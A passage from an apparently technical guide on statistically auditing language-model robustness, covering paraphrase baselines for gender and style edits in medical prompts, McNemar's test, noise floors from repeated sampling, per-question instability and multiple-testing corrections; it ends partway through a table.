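Auditors can avoid relying on a single margin by reporting the narrowest one the data support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even trivial effects would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence, which need a margin chosen in advance. One of its bounds was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as too wide to be conclusive.

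In the example with 500 answers per prompt, the bound is 9.5 points. A clinic that can tolerate a 10-point change could accept the assistant's response to spelling mistakes, while one that can tolerate only 5 points would need more evidence or a better model.

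## Comparing a targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase

An auditor can compare the effect of an edit with the effect of harmlessly rewording the same prompts, instead of choosing a margin. Zihao Yang, Mosh Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Byron Wallace propose this paraphrase baseline in *Compared to What?* (2026) for audits that change one attribute, such as a patient's gender, and treat that attribute as the cause of any change in the answers. For a single yes/no question, Acharyya and colleagues use a range of equivalent wordings for a similar purpose.

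### Changing a patient's gender also changes the wording

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and models react to wording even when the meaning stays the same. A different answer after a gender swap might therefore be due to gender or to an effect that almost any edit would have had. To attribute the change to gender, the auditor has to show that it exceeds what rewording alone causes.

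Yang and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference. To change a patient's gender in a prompt, an auditor could write "patient gender: female", replace the pronouns or change the name. The effect of gender has a single value only if all these versions have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If the assumption fails, the auditor can define the edit more narrowly or repeat the audit with many versions to see whether the effect is stable. A third option, which Yang and colleagues use, is to estimate an average effect and compare it with the effect of rewording.

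The opening example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender should be irrelevant. One version of each question had its gendered words swapped, and a separate version had one sentence paraphrased by GPT-5.2. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and to 14.1% after the paraphrase. Without the paraphrase for comparison, an auditor might have reported that about one diagnosis in seven depended on the patient's gender.

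The difference of 0.8 points is not significant (one-sided p = 0.27), but a real difference is still possible. If we ignore the pairing of the questions, the standard error is √(0.149 × 0.851/919 + 0.141 × 0.859/919) ≈ 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 points. At the upper end, swapping gender would change over 25% more answers than paraphrasing does. The p-value implies that pairing narrows the margin of error from about 3.2 points to about 2.6.

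A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall, but the evidence that it reacted to gender was stronger. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04), and a finer measure based on answer probabilities gave p = 0.02. Neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the experiment's four tests, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0125.

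### Matching the size of the edit

Larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues reworded 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient should self-manage at home. The share of answers that differed from the original rose from 6% to 14% as the edits grew. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 40% could therefore hide a real effect of gender. If the swap changed many more tokens than the paraphrase, the comparison could show a gender effect that doesn't exist.

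To match the two edits in size, they count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the original prompt from the edited one, and divide by the original's length. GPT-5.2 then gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that ratio. If every attempt misses, they use the closest one that does not exceed the target. In one description of a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase replaced only "somewhat" with "fairly".

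This worked for edits to gender, where 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the tolerance. It mostly failed for two edits to style. The "uncertain" edit adds hedges such as "maybe", and the "colorful" edit adds exclamations and words such as "really". Both typically changed more than half the tokens, and some made the text several times longer. Of the 196 edits with targets above 20%, nearly all stylistic, only 43 had paraphrases within the tolerance. The other paraphrases fell short of their targets by 27 percentage points on average. An edit's effect more easily exceeds that of a paraphrase that changes too little, so the mismatch can't explain a non-significant result, but it can exaggerate a significant one.

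Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The colorful edit flipped Llama-3.1-8B's answers about self-management more often than either baseline did, by 26 percentage points over the added sentence and 17 over the matched paraphrase. For the 70B model, the differences were 10 and 2 points.

### From flipped answers to shifted probabilities

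The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer differs between two versions of the prompt. Mutual information measures how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. If p(a, b) is the share of prompts with answer a before and b after, and p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares, it equals

Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

A related measure, the φ coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of yes/no answers. All three measures aggregate only the final answers, so they usually miss a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

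For one-word answers, the auditor can instead compare the model's next-token probability of "yes" before and after the edit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change and is 0.021 bits for a fall from 95% to 85%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, is 0.051 nats for the same fall. It has no upper limit, so a few confident answers that reverse can dominate its average.

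None of these measures shows whether an edit made "yes" more or less likely in general. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer of interest. For each text, they subtract the log-odds after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the gender swap, and fit

difference = β × d + error,

where d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. A β of −0.5 means that swapping to female lowers the log-odds by half a unit and swapping to male raises it by the same amount.

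The tests treat different things as random:

| Measure | Data | Test | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, mutual information, φ | Majority of three sampled answers | Bootstrap that redraws whole cases | Cases and sampled answers |
| Jensen–Shannon, Kullback–Leibler | Next-token probabilities | One-sided paired t-test | Cases |
| Regression coefficient β | Next-token log-odds | One-sided t-test | Cases |
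| Jensen–Shannon against repeats of the original | Ten sampled answers per prompt | Permutation within each case | Sampled answers |

Each case consists of an original prompt, its edited version and its paraphrase. The next-token probabilities for a fixed prompt are the same every time, apart from rounding, so running the same prompt again would add no information. The uncertainty comes from which patients are in the dataset and how GPT-5.2 happened to reword each description.

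Many hosted models, including Claude, don't provide answer probabilities, which also have little meaning for open-ended answers. An auditor can instead estimate the rate of "yes" by sampling repeated answers to each prompt. But with 20 moderately varied answers per prompt, sampling noise alone produces a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.02, as much as a real fall in that rate from 95% to 85%. The auditor should therefore collect as many answers to the paraphrase as to the targeted edit.

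### MedPerturb with a paraphrase baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4, with 36 medical students. Models and students read patient descriptions with the gender swapped or removed, or with uncertain or colorful language, and answered whether the patient should self-manage, needed a visit, and needed resources such as tests or a referral. Mutual information between the answers before and after an edit was higher for the students in nearly every comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than people.

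Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and added matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant after correction, all for the colorful edit on the 8B model. These five came from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, because several measures detected the same change. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

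The results are very different when an edit is compared with sampling noise instead of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original and edited prompt, and in 14 of the 24 combinations the answers differed by more than repeated sampling would explain. Twelve of those 14 differences were not significant when compared with a paraphrase. These 12 included all six combinations with uncertain language and two in which a gender swap changed the 70B model's answers.

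Some of this drop may come from the change of test. A permutation test can reject if the edited answers differ at all from the originals, while the paraphrase test rejects only if the edit causes more change on average than rewording does. The two tests also use different data. Yang and colleagues do not try to separate these causes. Drawing ten answers to every paraphrase as well would have allowed a comparison on the same measure.

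The original conclusion has another weakness that a paraphrase baseline doesn't fix. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are split. If a model recommends tests for 99 of 100 patients and gives exactly the same answers after an edit, its mutual information is only 0.06. If a student's answers are evenly split and the edit changes 10% of them, half in each direction, its mutual information is 0.37. The student therefore appears more stable than a model whose answers didn't change at all.

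MedPerturb made this kind of comparison between models and students. The models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended tests or other resources, while the students recommended self-management much more often. Gourabathina and colleagues chose mutual information because shifts are hard to see in averages this close to 0 or 1, but the same imbalance also lowers the models' mutual information scores. The models may still be more sensitive than the students, but this measure can't show it.

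### Could the tests have found a moderate effect?

Yang and colleagues ran a positive control by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, and every measure was significant. For a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. Four measures were not significant on the 8B model, and the p-value for the Kullback–Leibler divergence was just below the cut-off, at 0.046.

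These controls show that the method can detect an enormous effect and usually does not flag a trivial one. To test effects between these extremes, Yang and colleagues added random noise to the models' real log-odds to imitate rewording, and further noise to imitate the targeted edit. The two divergences reliably detected moderate effects, but the flip rate, mutual information and φ detected them little more often than the 5% expected by chance. When 99 of 100 answers were "yes", mutual information and φ never detected an effect.

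This makes the finding that only 5 of 120 tests were significant weaker evidence that the models are insensitive to gender and style. Seventy-two of the tests used the three aggregate measures and had little chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. Of the 48 tests that used the divergences, four were significant.

One hundred patients is also a small sample for a test with a corrected cut-off of 0.004. If paraphrases flip 5% of the answers, a targeted edit would have to flip about 21% for the flip-rate test to have 80% power, by the usual formula and ignoring pairing. The divergence tests have more power, but the simulation can't show how much more they would have for a real gender effect, because its simulated edit moved answers up and down at random, while a biased model's answers may move mostly one way.

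### Small shifts in one direction

To look for such a bias, Yang and colleagues used Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. They selected biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words, and asked two Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession. They expected swapping a biography to female to make "professor" less likely. The table gives the results for the 8B model, measured against matched paraphrases.

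| Measure | Effect, 4,472 biographies | p | Effect, 1,724 biographies | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | +0.6 points | <0.001 | +0.3 points | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | −0.045 | <0.001 | −0.022 | 0.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | +0.004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | +0.004 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Regression coefficient β | −0.52 | <10⁻²⁰ | −0.55 | <10⁻²⁰ |

The larger model had a β of about −0.49 on the larger sample. This bias is almost certainly real, but it rarely changes the model's answer, because the model was undecided on few biographies. When the model is undecided, a shift of −0.5 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and at a log-odds of 10 the same shift only lowers the probability from 99.995% to 99.993%.

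A strong signed result can reflect how consistent a shift is more than how large it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate survey respondents, divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. It notes that a model that moves every respondent by the same small amount gets a large score, so it also reports each shift relative to the spread of real people's answers.

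A directional effect can matter even when it is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Suppose a model is undecided on each of 70 applications. Paraphrasing raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 for half of them and lowers it by 1 for the other half, while changing the applicant's race raises it by 1 for all of them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original is the same in every case, so the unsigned test can't detect a difference. But the probability of "yes" averages 50% after the paraphrases and 73% after the change of race. The paired difference in log-odds averages 1, with a standard error of about 0.12, so a signed test would easily detect it.

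Yang and colleagues re-analysed DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of high-stakes yes/no decisions about people. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that changed his gender, race or age, across 70 scenarios. On Llama-3.1-70B, changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and changing his age to 100 lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures, for either Llama model.

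All five tests measure how much the answers changed but not in which direction, so the "0 of 14" result isn't evidence that the model treats the groups alike. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because they compared every profile with the same reference, which leaves no swaps in opposite directions. However, a paired t-test on the signed difference between each profile and its paraphrase would need no new data and could show whether the average shift of 1.00 reflects a consistent preference or large, scattered changes.

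Paraphrases can also shift a model's output in a consistent direction, so a signed test still needs a paraphrase baseline. In Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, rewording significantly changed the average probability that GPT-2 Large would refuse treatment in all 28 comparisons at the 0.05 level, and in 18 after correction, compared with only five of the 28 comparisons between demographic groups after correction. When Yang and colleagues ran signed regressions on race with GPT-2 and two Qwen3 models, none of the six comparisons with a matched paraphrase was significant.

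Even a signed test against paraphrases doesn't fully separate gender from the words that express it. If a model responds less favorably to the token "she" for some reason unrelated to gender, every swap from "he" to "she" will show the effect. An auditor who wants to know why the model reacts should signal gender in several ways, such as pronouns, names and explicit labels. The reason may not matter to the people affected, because descriptions of women usually contain those words.

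### Paraphrases that change the case

The baseline assumes that paraphrases leave the right answer unchanged. If some paraphrases alter the meaning, they cause legitimate changes in the answers, and the targeted edit must then have a larger effect to be distinguishable from the baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

One of their examples shows the problem. The colorful version of the sneezing patient's message was so long that GPT-5.2 had to more than double the original's length to come close. The resulting "paraphrase" adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether the patient should "consider this urgent". A doctor could reasonably weigh both when deciding whether the patient needs a visit.

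Auditors can screen paraphrases before using them. For example, saillab's leaderboard for questions about chest X-rays includes only pairs that GPT-5-mini judged equivalent. A second model agreed on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs, and clinicians audited 1,200 pairs. A faithful paraphrase of the same size may be impossible for a long stylistic edit, so the auditor could shorten the edit.

Other controls are possible, and the conclusion can depend on the measure. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compared swapping people's names in a search system with swapping nonsense words and numerals. A ratio intended to indicate identity bias was about as high for the controls as for the names, although swapping names changed the search scores far more than swapping numerals did. With five swap pairs per condition, the paper does not claim that the ratios are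 equivalent.

### Physicians as the yardstick

Gourabathina and colleagues appear not to have replied to the re-analysis. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between models and people on a larger scale, using 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, five models and ten physicians. They again concluded that the models are more sensitive than people to gender and tone, but they did not cite the re-analysis or add a paraphrase baseline.

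To address the possibility that an edit changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues ran one analysis on only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. On these cases, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8. The physicians' stability is partly a result of how the cases were selected. The models' losses are still informative, although the researchers note that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent.

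The two research groups mostly answer different questions. Yang and colleagues test whether a model reacts more to changes in gender or tone than to other rewording, while Gourabathina and colleagues test whether it reacts more than a physician does. A model that changed 15% of its recommendations after any rewording would show no special sensitivity to gender, but it could still be much less reliable than a physician.

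DeepSeek's results look like this kind of general fragility. On cases where the physicians' majority was stable, its accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell by 21 to 24 points after each of the four edits, from about 83% to 61%. Swapping gender, removing it, adding emphasis and adding doubt are unlikely to have specific effects of almost exactly the same size. GPT-4o wrote all the edited versions, so DeepSeek may have reacted to the rewriting itself. Alternatively, a fault may have affected how the edited prompts were processed. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o would test the first explanation, and running the unchanged original texts through the same script would test the second.

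## Stable averages and unstable individual answers

Benchmark studies of robustness usually mark each answer right or wrong and report how much an edit changes the model's accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Singh analyzed 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, they got different questions right.

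"The edit changed nothing" can therefore stand for two null hypotheses:

- The average null: the chance of a correct answer, averaged over all the questions, is the same for both versions of the prompt.
- The item-level null: the chance of a correct answer is the same on every single question.

If the item-level null is true, so is the average null, but the reverse doesn't hold. In an earlier example, spelling mistakes raised the rate of "yes" on half the questions and lowered it on the other half, so only the average null was true.

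### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions, once in the original wording and once after an edit, with these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong before the edit | 55 | 145 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.5%. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for judging such a difference when both percentages come from the same items. The 885 questions whose result stayed the same add nothing to the difference, so the test uses only the 115 that flipped. If the average null is true, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and the test statistic is

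χ² = (60 − 55)² / (60 + 55) ≈ 0.22.

The result is not significant (p = 0.64), since the test statistic would have to exceed 3.84. The exact version of the test, the earlier calculation for 60 patients at temperature zero, gives p = 0.71. At least 69 of the 115 flips would have to go the same way for a significant result.

A given net loss in accuracy becomes harder to detect as more answers flip between right and wrong, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, which adapts McNemar's test to compressed models. If 20 questions go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right, p is about 2 in a million. If 70 go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, the net loss is still 20, but p is 0.08.

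The test says nothing about the item-level null. In the example it finds no change in the average, although 11.5% of the results flipped.

### Synonyms in 15,858 exam questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether rewording questions changes average accuracy. A Llama model rewrote benchmark questions in two ways, by substituting synonyms and by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Another 23 models of various sizes then answered the original and rewritten questions at temperature zero.

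On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. The drop was significant at p < 0.001 for 22 of the 23 models after synonym substitution, and significant for 19 after rearrangement. With 15,858 questions, drops of this size were almost certain to be significant. A net loss of 1.64 points would be significant at the 0.05 level even if every answer had switched between right and wrong.

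Kostić and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and the number of flipped answers affected whether a drop in score was significant. Mistral Large's drop of 1.8 points after rearrangement was significant, but Qwen3-235B's larger drop of 2.1 points after synonym substitution was not. These results are possible only if fewer than about 85 answers flipped for Mistral and more than about 100 for Qwen. The published scores show only the net changes, so readers can't learn more than this about individual questions.

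The synonyms may also have made some questions harder. In one published example, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", Abraham Maslow's psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate over that too, so part of the 7.72 points may be due to worse questions rather than poor robustness.

### How many answers flip when the prompt stays the same?

*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits, reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed accuracy but changed around fifty answers on every model. To interpret that number, or the 115 flips in the example, the auditor needs to know how many answers change between two runs of the same prompt.

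If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, exactly one of two independent answers will be correct with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that has a 50% chance on 230 of the 1,000 questions, and always gives the same answer to the rest, will produce 115 flips on average between two identical runs. The edit in the example might therefore have had no effect. If the model were deterministic, the edit would have caused all 115 flips.

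Published flip rates vary widely. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice at temperature zero with the same command, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the serving software, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of results. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% flipped on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found flips in 5.4% of 4,116 model-question pairs, with counts per model ranging from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An auditor therefore has to measure the rate for the model and settings under test.

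Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, made this comparison for Clef, a Cloudflare model that chooses between fixed options. Of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version got 436 wrong that the original got right, and 430 right that the original got wrong, so the number of correct answers fell by only six. On a subset of 2,400 questions, compression changed 3.5% of the answers, while restarting the server or changing the software, batch size or low-level routines never changed more than 0.92%. Compression therefore caused most of the changes, although McNemar's test on the full set would give p = 0.84.

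Variation from rerunning a prompt and variation from rewording it have to be measured on the same scale to be compared. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that require calling a software function, and varied the prompts harmlessly, for example by collapsing spaces. Accuracy hardly changed, and they report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But the rewording figure is the standard deviation of the change on a single task, while the rerunning figure is the standard deviation of the change in a 150-task average, which is much smaller because of the averaging. Their data allow a fairer comparison, using the share of results that differ. This share is roughly the square of the single-task standard deviation for rewording, and 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) for reruns, where p is the accuracy and r is the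 correlation between runs.

| Model | Results that differ between reruns | Results that differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording clearly mattered for the smallest model and probably for Gemini, but for Llama 3.3 70B it changed no more results than repetition did.

Kübler and colleagues object to judging models by flips, because "there is no principled way to formulate a null hypothesis about flips". That is true if the auditor has only one run of each prompt. A second run of the original prompt makes a test possible, because under the item-level null the rerun and the edited run are interchangeable. Suppose the edit flips 115 answers and the rerun flips 80. Of the three answers to each question, the edited prompt's answer is the odd one out on 75 questions and the rerun's on 40. McNemar's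 test on 75 against 40 gives χ² ≈ 10.7 and p ≈ 0.001, so the edit changed the answer probabilities on some questions.

Like DBPA, this test can't detect a change on questions that the model originally got right half the time. The auditor needs many answers to each of those questions.

### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected 20 answers per question in each condition. Their edit added about 10,000 tokens of meaningless text before the question. The text consists of pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju", so it gives the model no clue and no plausible distraction.

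They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and twice after each of ten nonsense texts, at temperature 1.

For each question i, Δᵢ is the accuracy with the nonsense, averaged over the ten texts, minus the accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

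- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all the questions. If four questions change by +20, −20, +10 and −10 points, average accuracy doesn't move, but instability is 15.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fell the most.

Each cell of the table gives the change in average accuracy, the instability and the worst-tail degradation, all in percentage points. The last two are corrected for sampling noise.

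| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
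| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

The average accuracy of gpt-5.5 never changed by more than 0.9 points, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by 10 to 12 points on three of the four benchmarks. The most extreme case is Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where accuracy fell by 3 points overall and by 53 points on the worst 19 questions. Gemini on GPQA had the highest instability, 13.6, but the effect was less hidden because average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, which any benchmark report would have shown.

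Low values can also mislead. Without the nonsense, gpt-4.1 answered only 3.8% of the HLE questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4, so models allowed to reason at length would probably score better than they do in the table.

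### Why instability is above zero even when nothing has changed

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in both conditions. With 20 answers per condition, the difference between the two measured rates averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.158. The absolute difference can't be negative, so it has a noise floor above zero, as DBPA's divergence does. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard deviation, so the average absolute difference here is about 0.126. On a benchmark made up of such questions, the auditor would measure an instability of about 12.6 percentage points even if the perturbation had no effect.

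Halving this floor takes 80 answers per condition. The floor also depends on how often the model answers the question correctly. With 20 answers per condition, it is about 0.07 for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and zero for one it always gets right.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor with a bootstrap:

1. For each question, take the 20 answers given without the nonsense.
2. Draw 20 of them at random, with replacement, as a pretend baseline, and draw ten pairs in the same way as pretend answers to the ten texts.
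3. Compute instability and worst-tail degradation from these draws.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The averages are the noise floors, which they subtract from the observed values.

Subtracting the noise floor removes much of the observed instability. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points observed. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, it accounted for 5.3 of 6.6 points.

### The worst 10% are partly the unluckiest 10%

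Worst-tail degradation has a higher noise floor than instability because the auditor uses the same data to pick the worst questions and to measure how far their accuracy fell. A question can land in the worst 10% because its true accuracy fell, or because it got lucky answers before the edit and unlucky ones after it. If every question has a 50% chance of being answered correctly both before and after the edit, the worst tenth will appear to fall by about 1.75 standard deviations, or 28 points. If the auditor sampled new answers to those questions, their accuracy would show no fall on average.

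As a check, Zhang and colleagues split the answers in each condition in half. They used one half to pick the worst 10% of questions and the other to measure how far those questions fell, then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. Luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so the measured fall is unbiased for the questions picked.

| Model and benchmark | Observed fall | Minus the noise floor | Split-sample estimate (95% interval) |
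|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 (5.8 to 18.4) |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 (19.9 to 38.1) |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.6 | 8.5 | 10.1 (1.7 to 20.9) |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 65.3 | 53.2 | 61.7 (40.0 to 74.8) |

The interval excludes zero for all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. This result is the study's best evidence against the item-level null because it doesn't depend on subtracting an estimated floor. The estimates are somewhat conservative, since half the data isn't enough to identify the worst questions perfectly.

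The same questions also tend to change in both split halves. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in the two halves averaged 0.73 across models, whereas pure noise would give about zero. The correlation between different models was 0.00, so an auditor can't use one model's fragile questions to predict another's.

Splitting the data also matters when testing explanations for changes in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked whether accuracy changed more on questions where the model had been uncertain. When they measured uncertainty and accuracy change from the same answers, the correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale. When they used separate answers for each, it fell to 0.21.

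### What subtracting the floor does not fix

Noise adds less to a question's measured absolute change when the true change is large. If a question's accuracy truly falls from 75% to 25%, noise is about as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so the measured value averages about 50 points. Subtracting that question's floor of about 11 points leaves 39, which is too low. This probably explains why the subtracted value for the worst tail is below the split-sample estimate in 31 of the 32 combinations. Zhang and colleagues describe the subtraction as a noise correction, not an unbiased estimate of the effect.

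The opposite error affects questions the model nearly always gets right. If the true rate is 95%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 baseline answers are correct, in which case resampling them produces no noise. On average, the bootstrap estimates a floor of 0.040 for such a question, while the true floor is 0.051.

The floor also comes only from the stored baseline answers, so it leaves out any change in the service between the two conditions. An A/A control would include such changes. Δᵢ averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value, so a text that helps on a question can cancel one that hurts, and two answers per text are too few to tell whether this happened.

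An adjusted instability of 2.4 is not a test result either. An auditor could test the item-level null directly with a permutation test that shuffles answers within each question and uses instability as the statistic. The p-value would need no correction for the noise floor, because every shuffle contains the same noise.

Per-question stability may also help predict which answers are correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) sampled 30 answers to each question with and without an irrelevant opening sentence, and found that answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. The baseline is again repetition, here how well agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged prompt predicts correctness. On arithmetic problems, the chance that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one was 0.92 for their stability measure and 0.86 for agreement alone.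 On high-school statistics questions, the figures were 0.60 and 0.58, so adding the sentence barely improved on repetition.

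## Testing many perturbations and stopping early

Most audits test more than one edit. Suppose the auditor of the medical assistant tries 20 harmless edits and tests each at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. For m tests at level α, it is 1 − (1 − α)^m, so an auditor who tries enough harmless edits will almost certainly find one that appears to matter.

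The tests are rarely independent, because the auditor usually compares every edit with the same batch of answers to the original prompt. If that batch is unusual, many edits will look significant together. Fewer audits contain a false alarm than if the tests were independent, but those that do tend to contain several. The average number of false alarms per audit is still mα, or one for 20 edits at α = 0.05.

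### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

An auditor can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that an audit produces any false alarm. The false discovery rate is the share of an audit's significant results that are false alarms, averaged over many audits (an audit with no significant results counts as zero).

Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with α/m. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α however the tests depend on one another.
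- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects less.
- Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, then rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

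The table applies all three methods to eight invented p-values at the 0.05 level. A cut-off is in bold if the edit is significant under that method.

| Edit | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian persona | 0.001 | **0.0063** | **0.0063** | **0.0063** |
| All capitals | 0.007 | 0.0063 | **0.0071** | **0.0125** |
| Three typos | 0.008 | 0.0063 | **0.0083** | **0.0188** |
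| Hedging words | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | **0.0250** |
| Patient's sex | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | **0.0313** |
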